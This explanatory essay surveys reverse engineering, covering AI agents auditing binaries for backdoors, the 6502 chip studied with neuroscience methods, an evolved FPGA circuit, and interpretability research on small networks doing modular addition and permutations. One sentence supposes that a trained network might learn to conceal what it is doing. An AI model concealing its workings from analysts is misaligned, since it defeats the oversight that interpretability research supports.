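In February, the software company Quesma tested whether agents could find backdoors (hidden code that lets an attacker in) in programs of about 40 megabytes. Quesma's *Introducing BinaryAudit* reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49 per cent of them. Its predecessor found 37 per cent, according to Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*. Most models also raised many false alarms, a serious problem for anyone checking many mostly harmless programs.

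*Humans vs. Machines* (October 2026) compared nine models with human analysts on two small binaries. The three best models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, understood the programs about as well as the analysts did and were much faster. The analysts stayed close to the program's structure and often returned to functions they had already seen, while the strong agents jumped around, collected a lot of code and rarely reread it. The agents' approach may work less well on a program too large to take in at once.

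Larger programs are harder for agents. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs for DAPLab's *SRE-Bench*. The programs average 16,900 lines, and no model could have seen them in training. Combining them with 44 kinds of protection against analysis produced 262 binaries. The best of five leading models scored 61.4 per cent on average and fully solved 31.5 per cent. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) notes that more than half of the protections have no public implementation, so agents could not just recall how to defeat them. Models have improved since these tests, so the scores probably understate what agents could do by the end of the year.

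A customer of the security company Quarkslab concluded that obfuscation was obsolete, after a model recovered the hidden text from one of its protected libraries. *Defeating AI-Assisted Reverse Engineering (or at Least Trying To)* describes how Quarkslab tested this claim by giving agents increasingly protected binaries, and concludes that the customer was partly right.

### What analysts can still rely on

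Analysts working without the maker's help can still rely on meanings that somebody designed. The processor's manual documents some of these, and system functions, file formats, encryption methods and Profibus numbers also have published meanings. Yona describes a harder case, software from an unfamiliar router, where the analyst may not recognise the instruction set. The analyst can still assume that somebody designed it and that it must have ways to move data and repeat a step.

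Malware comes without a specification. Analysts partly make up for this with specifications of the things it touches, such as the IR-1's normal speed.

Reverse engineers can usually repeat a program's run, but sometimes only with difficulty. One expert in the study worked entirely from the disassembly because the program came from a cheap camera and was hard to run anywhere else. Symantec had a controller but no industrial plant to connect it to, so it demonstrated the Stuxnet attack with balloons.

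Ground truth is as plentiful for disassemblers as for decompilers, and VUSec's *Disassembly* makes the ground truth from the 2016 study publicly available. But analysts rarely have ground truth about what a program is for. They could check their conclusions about Stuxnet because an older version happened to turn up, and analysts of other malware may never get such a check.

Most programs have parts that people wrote to be read, since even malware authors write functions and use standard libraries. Obfuscation hides this structure, usually after the author has finished writing the program. A trained network never had parts written for people to read, though it might still learn to conceal what it is doing.

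Analysts often get help from people other than a program's makers. For Stuxnet, that help came from the Profibus expert, the official who knew the centrifuge's frequency and the engineers who labelled the valves. Security companies pay for this kind of work and for decompilers, and they can often protect their customers before anyone understands the whole program.

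## A chip studied without its manual and a circuit nobody designed

Even malware analysts can rely on meanings that somebody designed. People design ordinary software, and analysts can consult documentation for the machine it runs on. Two hardware experiments each removed one of these conditions. In one, researchers studied a chip that engineers understand completely, but their methods made no use of its design. In the other, the manufacturer had documented every part of the chip, but no person had designed the circuit that ran on it.

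### A processor as a laboratory animal

The MOS 6502 is a simple processor that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and an almost identical version ran the Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections between the processor's 3,510 switching transistors. The resulting wiring diagram was good enough to simulate the voltage on every wire while the chip ran its original games.

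Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, treated this simulation as neuroscientists treat an animal. They applied popular methods for analysing brain data and checked whether the results explained how the chip works. Nobody has a known answer to check such results against when studying a brain. They chose the chip because, as Jonas put it in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, "we understand it on every level".

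The "behaviours" were three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, each run for ten seconds as it started up. Nobody played them, because the simulator was too slow and lacked the hardware for the controls.

An engineer would explain the chip as a machine that repeats one cycle. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. For an addition, these are the registers that hold the numbers and a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains one-bit adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of a few transistors each. A one-bit adder works like one column of an addition on paper. It takes a bit from each number, $a$ and $b$, and a carry $c$ from the column to the right:

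$$\text{sum} = a \oplus b \oplus c \qquad\qquad \text{carry} = (a \wedge b) \vee (b \wedge c) \vee (a \wedge c)$$

The sum is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1, and the carry is 1 if at least two are. Eight such adders in a row can add two bytes. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience would lead to a description like this.

### Donkey Kong transistors

Neuroscientists learn about a part of the brain by studying what an animal can no longer do after that part is damaged, or lesioned. Jonas and Kording lesioned every transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

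| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) A researcher who knew nothing about processors might conclude that some of the 186 were Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors perform simple functions that any program may use.

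Such a result could arise if a lesion made one adder always report a carry of 0. Additions would still be correct whenever that adder had nothing to carry. A game that never needs that carry while starting up would start normally, but one that does might crash. The lesion test would then link the transistor to the game that crashed, even though the transistor is no more specific to that game than to the other. No lesion in the chip could have revealed how Donkey Kong works either, because the game's program is stored on the cartridge and reaches the processor one instruction at a time.

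### Recording everything

The other methods used recordings of the chip's activity or its wiring diagram. Most gave results that looked much like those from real brains.

| Method | Result | What the design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types", such as those that store a state and those that invert a signal | All are physically the same type |
| Tuning curves | A few transistors switched more at certain brightnesses of the screen | The five examples shown did not directly control brightness |
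| Correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs were almost independent, but the group as a whole was not | The parts interact in very simple ways |
| Average activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |

A tuning curve plots the activity of a neuron, or here a transistor, against some property of the outside world. Brightness probably seemed to matter because both the display and the processor's activity change between stages of a game.

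Jonas and Kording also tested for Granger causality, which means that one region's past activity helps predict another region's future activity beyond what the other region's own past predicts. The test correctly detected that the instruction decoder influences the status bits (which record, for example, whether a result was zero) and that the registers influence the accumulator, where results collect. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it detected communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. The true findings could be told from the false ones only because the chip's design was known.

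The last method, dimensionality reduction, used all the transistors at once. It approximates a large table of activity $X$, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment, by the product of two much smaller tables:

$$X \approx WH$$

$H$ holds a few patterns of activity over time, and $W$ records how strongly each transistor takes part in each pattern. Jonas and Kording chose six patterns by hand, the number they found easiest to interpret. They then compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

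This result came closest to finding real parts of the design. But the patterns were unlabeled, and the researchers could identify one as the clock only because they had a list of signals from people who knew the chip. Knowing that the chip has a clock also doesn't explain how it adds.

### What was missing

Critics have faulted different parts of the study. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues objected to the behaviours it used. They argued that ten seconds of a game with no player is only a fragment, and that even a complete recording would not have helped much, because the researchers were not testing any hypothesis about what the chip had to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study the game's moving figures, scores and responses to the joystick, and then look for the parts of the chip that produce them.

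Jonas and Kording largely agree about the choice of task. The engineer's study of the game would probably lead first to the program on the cartridge. The chip can run any program, so watching one game might reveal little about the cycle that all programs share. A program that only adds would have been a more useful task. Jonas and Kording similarly suggest that the lesion results would have been far more meaningful if they had controlled exactly which code was running.

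Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, blamed the practice of removing one part at a time. If two parts can each do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, so the test misses the contribution of both. They evolved a small network to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections hardly affected the score, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion.

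To resolve this, they removed parts in many combinations and computed Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly:

$$\phi_i = \text{average of } \big[\, v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \,\big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the score when only the parts in $S$ are working. The average is over all orders of adding the parts, and $S$ contains the parts that come before $i$ in each order. Two interchangeable parts each get half the credit, because each comes first in half the orders. The researchers sampled 1,000 orders, and neuron 0 ranked as the most important.

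The ranking is better than the one from single lesions, but it doesn't explain how the parts work. Even a perfectly fair ranking of the 6502's transistors by importance would not reveal that some of them form an adder. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to study the network's mechanism to learn that neuron 0 mattered because it suppressed its own activity.

Others think the problem was a lack of theory. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that the chip study lacked "a prior theory of which structures perform which computational roles", not data. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had already imagined a researcher who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that a working picture requires the video card. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) similarly argues that researchers need a formal definition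 of reverse engineering a circuit before they can say whether they have done it.

Jonas and Kording use adders to show how theory could help. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. The formulas above predict the sum and carry for all eight combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$, so a researcher who can control the inputs can try each combination and look for two wires that match the predictions. Experts look for beacons in a binary in much the same way. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that this is difficult to apply to brains because, although a module-by-module description of a chip would satisfy an engineer, nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has a hierarchy like the chip's.

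### A circuit that evolved

Adrian Thompson produced a circuit for which no such knowledge existed at the University of Sussex in 1996. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit can be changed by writing new settings to its memory. The chip has a grid of cells, each connected to its four neighbours, and the settings determine each cell's logical function and where its signals go. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the circuit, which used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid with 1,800 bits of settings.

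The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson did not supply a clock, which would have made this easy. The slower tone repeats once a millisecond, while a signal passes through a cell in less than five billionths of a second, so the cells had to measure intervals many thousands of times longer than their own delays.

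Thompson started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string into the real chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, five of each frequency, and added up the output voltage over each tone. The score was

$$\text{fitness} \propto \left|\; k_1 \sum_{t \in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t \;\right|$$

where $i_t$ is the total for tone $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the slow and fast tones. The score rises as the outputs for the two frequencies move apart, whichever is higher. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ are almost equal. Thompson adjusted them so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero, because otherwise evolution got stuck on such circuits. The best of the 50 survived unchanged, and the others were replaced by offspring that combined the bits of successful parents, with two or three random changes each.

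At first the best circuit produced a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations the best one roughly copied its input, and by generation 1,400 the output was a strange waveform that would be undesirable in digital design. The last visible errors disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson ran the process to generation 5,000, which took two to three weeks. It tried at most 250,000 of about $10^{542}$ possible circuits.

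### Cells connected to nothing

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program fix the output of randomly chosen cells at 0 or 1 and keep each change if the circuit worked as well as before. Only 32 cells had to stay active. A few of them had no connecting path to the circuit's output, yet fixing one of these severely damaged the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

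The search also had a weakness that matters for ablation in neural networks. Holding any one of several cells in a corner constant had too small an effect for the test to detect, so the program kept each change, but together the changes made the circuit noticeably worse. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to decide which of these cells the circuit needed.

The circuit worked perfectly across the temperature range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved. When a 60-watt light bulb next to the chip raised its temperature to 43 °C, the output for the fast tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts. When the laboratory windows were open on a cool evening and the chip was at 23.5 °C, the output for the slow tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts. The circuit's only time reference was the physical properties of its parts, which change with temperature.

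The circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, although a different member of the final population was almost perfect there. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit performed worse on a second chip of the same model. The 1,800 bits alone therefore did not fully determine what the circuit did, though it is too strong to say that it failed on other chips.

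### How much Thompson and Layzell explained

By 1999 Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, had worked out most of the mechanism. They first treated the cells as if they were ordinary logic gates, which gave them a diagram with three parts, A, B and C, all containing feedback loops. While the input is high, some gates in A and B have outputs that no longer depend on the loops. Both parts settle into a fixed state within 20 billionths of a second and stay there until the input falls.

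Tests on the real chip then showed that the output changes only immediately after the input falls. The circuit was measuring how long the input had been high, which is 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one. It also responded correctly to a single pulse, though it had never been tested on one during its evolution.

This was puzzling, because the circuit seemed to be completely inactive during the pulse. Thompson and Layzell found that the chip's power consumption fell to its resting level and that the internal signals they managed to bring out to a pin showed no activity. They also built a detector out of two cells to catch pulses too short to see from outside, and it caught none.

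Thompson and Layzell made a breakthrough when they went back to the circuit's first ancestor that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Part A of the final circuit does something similar, and parts B and C turn the first moments of this oscillation into a steady output. They could reproduce that stage in a simulation, which also explained the unconnected cells. These cells lie on or beside the paths from A to B and C, where the timing is critical. Changing the delays on those paths in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

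They never found out how the length of a pulse affects the way A starts to oscillate. Neither their simulation of the whole circuit nor a copy built from separate small chips could tell the tones apart. Their best guess was that some stray capacitance in the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. Their partial explanation was still enough to conclude that the circuit is very unlikely to start malfunctioning after a long period of normal operation, because every high input returns the logic to the same stable state.

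Other evolved circuits have been hard to explain too. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Layzell and another researcher, Bird, evolved oscillators and had difficulty understanding how they worked.

### What carries over to networks

Thompson and Layzell explained most of a circuit nobody had designed, while the analysts who studied the designed chip failed to understand it. The evolved circuit was easier partly because it was small, using 32 cells to do one job. But Thompson and Layzell also worked differently. They knew what the circuit was for, chose inputs that would distinguish one explanation from another, and built special equipment when an explanation needed a new test. This work is harder without a design, because nobody can supply a list of modules to look for, but understanding is still possible.

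Jonas and Kording's failure does not apply directly to neural networks. They were trying to recover the workings of a processor. In Olah's comparison, the processor corresponds to a network's architecture, which people already know, and the program on the cartridge corresponds to its weights. Researchers can also choose a network's inputs freely, as Jonas and Kording wished they could with the chip's code.

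Their experience with the methods is more relevant, because lesions, tuning curves and dimensionality reduction all closely resemble methods used in interpretability. On the chip, they produced orderly results that fell well short of an explanation, even though the data were perfect. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar situation for language models, where researchers have full access to the models' workings and many interesting results but little agreement on a framework.

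Networks also have no equivalent of the list of 25 known signals, so researchers who extract features with a sparse autoencoder cannot look up whether they divided the activations correctly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that a network's activity can be divided into such features in more than one way. The researchers who chose six patterns for the 6502 could also have divided its activity differently, but they could compare their result with the chip's design.

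Thompson's circuit gives some reason for optimism, because the part that nobody could explain has no obvious counterpart in a neural network. The circuit's behaviour depended on physical effects that the chip's logical description left out. A network's arithmetic describes it fully, and the same weights do the same thing on another machine, apart from small rounding differences. A neuron can affect the output only through connections that researchers can list. Researchers still have to explain an unfamiliar arrangement of known parts, as Thompson and Layzell mostly did, but with billions of weights instead of 32 cells.

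Kording later doubted that anyone could solve it at that size. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that a meaningful explanation has to be compact. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a short set of rules for Go, and attempts to shrink networks that recognise ordinary photographs had stalled at about 100,000 parameters. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that the networks need so many because the world is full of details that cannot be compressed. For example, no general principle implies that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that clowns often hold them.

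This argument is stronger against a complete explanation than against a useful one. A dictionary program contains thousands of definitions that nobody could derive from a rule, but a programmer can understand how it looks up a word without learning them all. Facts and methods may be harder to separate in a network, and Lillicrap and Kording give no way to tell in advance how far this can be done.

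They recommend studying how a network learns, since the training code fits on a few screens and people understand it. Thompson and Layzell's use of ancestors suggests that researchers can combine this with studying the finished product. The first circuit that responded to frequency showed its mechanism at the output, before further evolution hid it behind a steady voltage. Developers can save copies of a network's weights throughout training, so interpretability researchers can look for an early version that is similarly easier to understand.

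## A small network trained on modular addition

Researchers have come closest to explaining a whole trained network when the network was small and its task was simple mathematics. The best-known example is a network trained on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1.

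In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to do modular addition. Its input is $a$, $b$ and an equals sign. For each number, the network looks up an embedding, which is a list of 128 values set by training. A stage called attention then combines the information about $a$ and $b$ at the equals sign, in proportions that depend on the input. The result passes through 512 neurons like the one described earlier, and a last set of weights turns their activations into 113 scores, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest score.

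The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, so it had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed success, which researchers call grokking, suggested that the network had found a general method.

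### Addition on a circle

The method that Nanda and colleagues reconstructed places the numbers around a circle. Consecutive numbers are an angle $w = 2\pi k/p$ apart, where $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency.

1. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, the position of a clock hand pointing at $a$. It does the same for $b$.
2. Attention and the neurons combine these values into the position of a hand pointing at $a+b$:

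$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. The last weights compare this hand with every possible answer $c$:

$$\text{score}(c) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc) = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

A cosine is largest, at 1, when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score.

For 10 + 3 on a clock, $p$ is 12, $k$ is 1 and $w$ is 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87. The number 3 is at 90 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine 1. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is a hand at 30 degrees. The scores are:

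| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.87 | **1** | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The network never has to subtract 12, because the circle does it.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the best wrong answer at a single frequency scores 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. The network therefore used five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. A wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

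### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues discovered the method after noticing that activations throughout the network rose and fell regularly as $a$ and $b$ increased. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, and found that the embeddings contained only six of the 56 possible frequencies to any significant degree. Later parts of the network used five of the six. The last weights used just ten combinations of neurons. For each of the five frequencies, one combination closely followed $\cos(w(a+b))$ and another closely followed $\sin(w(a+b))$. The scoring formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores.

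The researchers then replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. A network that assigned equal probability to all 113 answers would have a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace 433 neurons with formulas in sines and cosines | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ parts of the neurons | $5.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
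| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neurons | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove the ten combinations | 5.27 |

These ablations are much more informative than the lesions on the 6502 chip, because the explanation had already predicted what would matter. In three of the tests, the network improved when the researchers removed all the activity that the explanation didn't cover. That activity is therefore probably noise, but the improvement also means that the formulas describe a slightly better network than the real one.

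Nanda and colleagues also applied the explanation to saved copies of the network from earlier in training. They measured how well each copy did with only the five frequencies and without them. The network memorised for about 1,400 passes, then gradually built the circular method over the next 8,000, while its accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. The sudden improvement came only when training removed the memorised answers. Barez and colleagues describe later work that treated grokking as a competition between the two solutions and used this idea to correctly predict new training behaviour.

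### A different algorithm for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. In some of them, they fixed the attention so that it always gave $a$ and $b$ equal weight. Fixed attention can only add values from $a$ and $b$, whereas ordinary attention can also help multiply them, as step 2 requires. The networks with fixed attention still learned the task, using a method the researchers called Pizza to distinguish it from the Clock method above.

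Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoints of 10 and 3, of 9 and 4, and of 11 and 2 all lie on one line through the centre, because each pair adds up to 13. The line runs at 15 degrees, half the angle of the answer, and the neurons double it. The resulting score has an extra factor:

$$\text{score}(c) = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

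The factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero for opposite numbers. The pair 1 and 7 and the pair 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, so Pizza cannot distinguish them, although their sums are 8 and 10. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but some pairs are nearly opposite. The networks use several circles, which compensates for this. One network got every answer right with six circles, but only 32.8 per cent right when the researchers left it a single circle.

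When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. Both formulas need to be tested, because a fairly good fit to one is weak evidence that the network uses it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each formula explains 81 per cent of the variance in scores generated with the other.

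Zhong and colleagues could shift networks from Pizza towards Clock by gradually restoring normal attention, and wider networks were more likely to use Pizza. Many networks used neither algorithm in a clean form. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on test pairs, only 34 per cent had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, which the researchers left for later study.

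Even for the circular networks, nobody had explained how the neurons did their part. Researchers had run every input through them and checked the output. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how neurons that merely replace negative values with zero can double an angle. Each neuron in a Pizza network responds to a wave shifted by its own angle $\varphi$, and its outgoing weights follow a wave shifted by $2\varphi$. The shifts are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

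$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\!\Big(0,\ \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\big)\Big)\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle of the area under the curve. Yip and colleagues found the same structure in another 150 networks. They also explained why the scores of some supposed Pizza networks looked more like Clock. These networks use a second frequency, twice the first, that makes up for the nearly opposite pairs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the computation in two-layer networks differently, as a majority vote among waves.

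Similar waves appear in other kinds of network. According to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), researchers have observed them in large language models doing arithmetic. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines an image generator trained to draw the sum of two pictured numbers. The generator's attention stage contains separate waves for $a$ and $b$, and the next stage contains their products, as the identities in step 2 require.

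### Rival explanations of one network

Modular addition belongs to a family of tasks called group operations. Another is combining permutations, which are reorderings of a set of objects. Five objects can be put in 120 orders, and doing one reordering after another always amounts to a single reordering. Two teams trained the same kind of network on this task and gave different explanations of how it worked.

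Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the Clock. Turning a clock hand is the same as multiplying by a 2 × 2 matrix, and mathematicians know sets of matrices that behave like permutations when multiplied. If $\rho(a)$ is the matrix for $a$, the network supposedly computes

$$\text{score}(c) = \operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. This is largest when $c$ is the right answer, because the inverse of its matrix then exactly undoes the other two. With clock matrices it equals $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so modular addition is a special case. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the main component that this predicts from the neurons, the loss rose from $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ to 7.55.

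Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number. They found that almost every neuron sorts permutations into blocks called cosets. One block might contain all the orders that put object 1 in fifth place. A neuron's inputs from $a$ and $b$ cancel exactly when the combined permutation falls into a certain block, and 25 such facts are enough to identify any order of five objects.

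They tested this with interventions on 128 networks. Swapping the embeddings of the two inputs cut accuracy from 99.99 per cent to 1 per cent. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution cut accuracy to zero, but reversing both changed nothing because the two still cancelled. The researchers also replaced the neurons' rule, $\max(0, x)$, with $|x|$. Accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$, which the matrix explanation does not predict. Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted both accounts.

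Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described real properties of the neurons but had not shown how the neurons work together. In their account, the network learns a set of points that each matrix rearranges. For five objects, these can be five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The account explains why networks learn one set of 4 × 4 matrices more often than another set of the same size. The first needs at least 25 neurons, and the second needs at least 100.

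Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network to which the coset explanation could not apply, and the effects were in the same direction as before. Stander's original results therefore supported the explanation less than they had seemed to, although the tests could have refuted it.

### Turning explanations into proofs

A more demanding test is to use the explanation to prove something about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that anyone can establish a small network's accuracy by running it on every input, without understanding it at all. If an explanation is good, it should allow a much shorter proof. In the version that Wu and colleagues used, a program takes these steps:

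1. It builds the simplified network that the explanation describes.
2. It works out by how much the right answer beats the others there.
3. It calculates the most by which the real network's scores could differ.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the difference in step 3. The real network must get these right.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this measures accuracy and simplicity together, because a vague explanation gives a weak guarantee and a complicated one leads to a long proof.

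Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by paying far more attention to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. The table gives averages for three strategies:

| Strategy | Operations needed | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
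| Use all of it | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks were equally accurate in all three rows. The guarantee weakens because no explanation accounts for every small irregularity in the weights, and a proof has to assume the irregularities combine in the worst possible way. In practice they mostly cancel, but Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why. The problem would grow with every layer of a larger network.

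For the permutation networks, the proofs distinguished between the rival explanations. Testing a network on all 14,400 pairs took 2.2 seconds. Proofs based on Wu's explanation took 0.75 seconds per network and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, while those based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them. Proofs based on Wu's explanation guaranteed nothing for about half the networks, and inspection showed that many of these work somewhat differently. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half. They add that a weak guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the proof's designer may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

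### Axioms from program analysis

Proofs of this kind test the final answer. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, wanted to test every step, and borrowed a method for it from software. Abstract interpretation is a way of analysing a program by tracking simplified values, such as "positive" instead of 7. Palumbo and colleagues translate a network's activations into symbols that people can read, and translate the symbols back into activations. An explanation then has to pass four tests on nearly all inputs:

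| | Explain one stage at a time | Explain everything up to that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Do the symbols match the activations? | Axiom 2 | Axiom 1 |
| Does the output stay the same if the explanation replaces the network's own computation? | Axiom 4 | Axiom 3 |

The right-hand column is harder because an error in one stage carries into the next. Palumbo and colleagues note that the evidence for the modular addition algorithm covers only the left-hand column.

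Their own network solves 2-SAT problems. Each problem is a list of conditions such as "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or not $x_2$", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. The problems had ten conditions and up to five variables, and the two-layer transformer got 99.76 per cent right. Its first layer collects the two halves of each condition in one place. The second layer in effect tests different assignments, and five variables allow only 32. Much faster methods exist for long problems, but the network was given only short ones. A researcher looking only for an efficient textbook algorithm would have missed what the network does.

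### Whether there is one right explanation

Two explanations might still pass every available test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. People can calculate XOR as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two methods give the same answers but produce different intermediate values.

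The researchers first cut the network down to parts that computed XOR on their own, then matched the neurons in each part with logical operations. Many parts computed XOR perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate values under intervention. Both algorithms matched the network with perfect scores, each in several places.

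Decompilers have a milder version of this problem, since different source code can pass the same recompilation test. It is milder because everyone agrees on what each instruction does, while the explanations that Méloux and colleagues found give conflicting accounts of the network's intermediate computations.

XOR may exaggerate the difficulty. It has only four possible inputs, so a value that is either 0 or 1 can follow only 16 patterns across them, and neurons will often match one by accident. A task with thousands of inputs should rule out many more candidate explanations. In the permutation networks, at least, closer study led to an account that included both rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Any explanation that lets someone predict or change a network's behaviour may be enough if that is all they want, but understanding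 what the network is actually doing requires stricter criteria.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To compare two networks, they make variants of each by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether a variant's activations resemble its own original's more than the other network's. If the activations are no closer to the original's, the two networks' explanations are probably equivalent, even if nobody knows what they are. Sun and Toneva tested this on networks built from six known programs for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four programs that sort the list scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another, and 0.01 when compared with the two that count.

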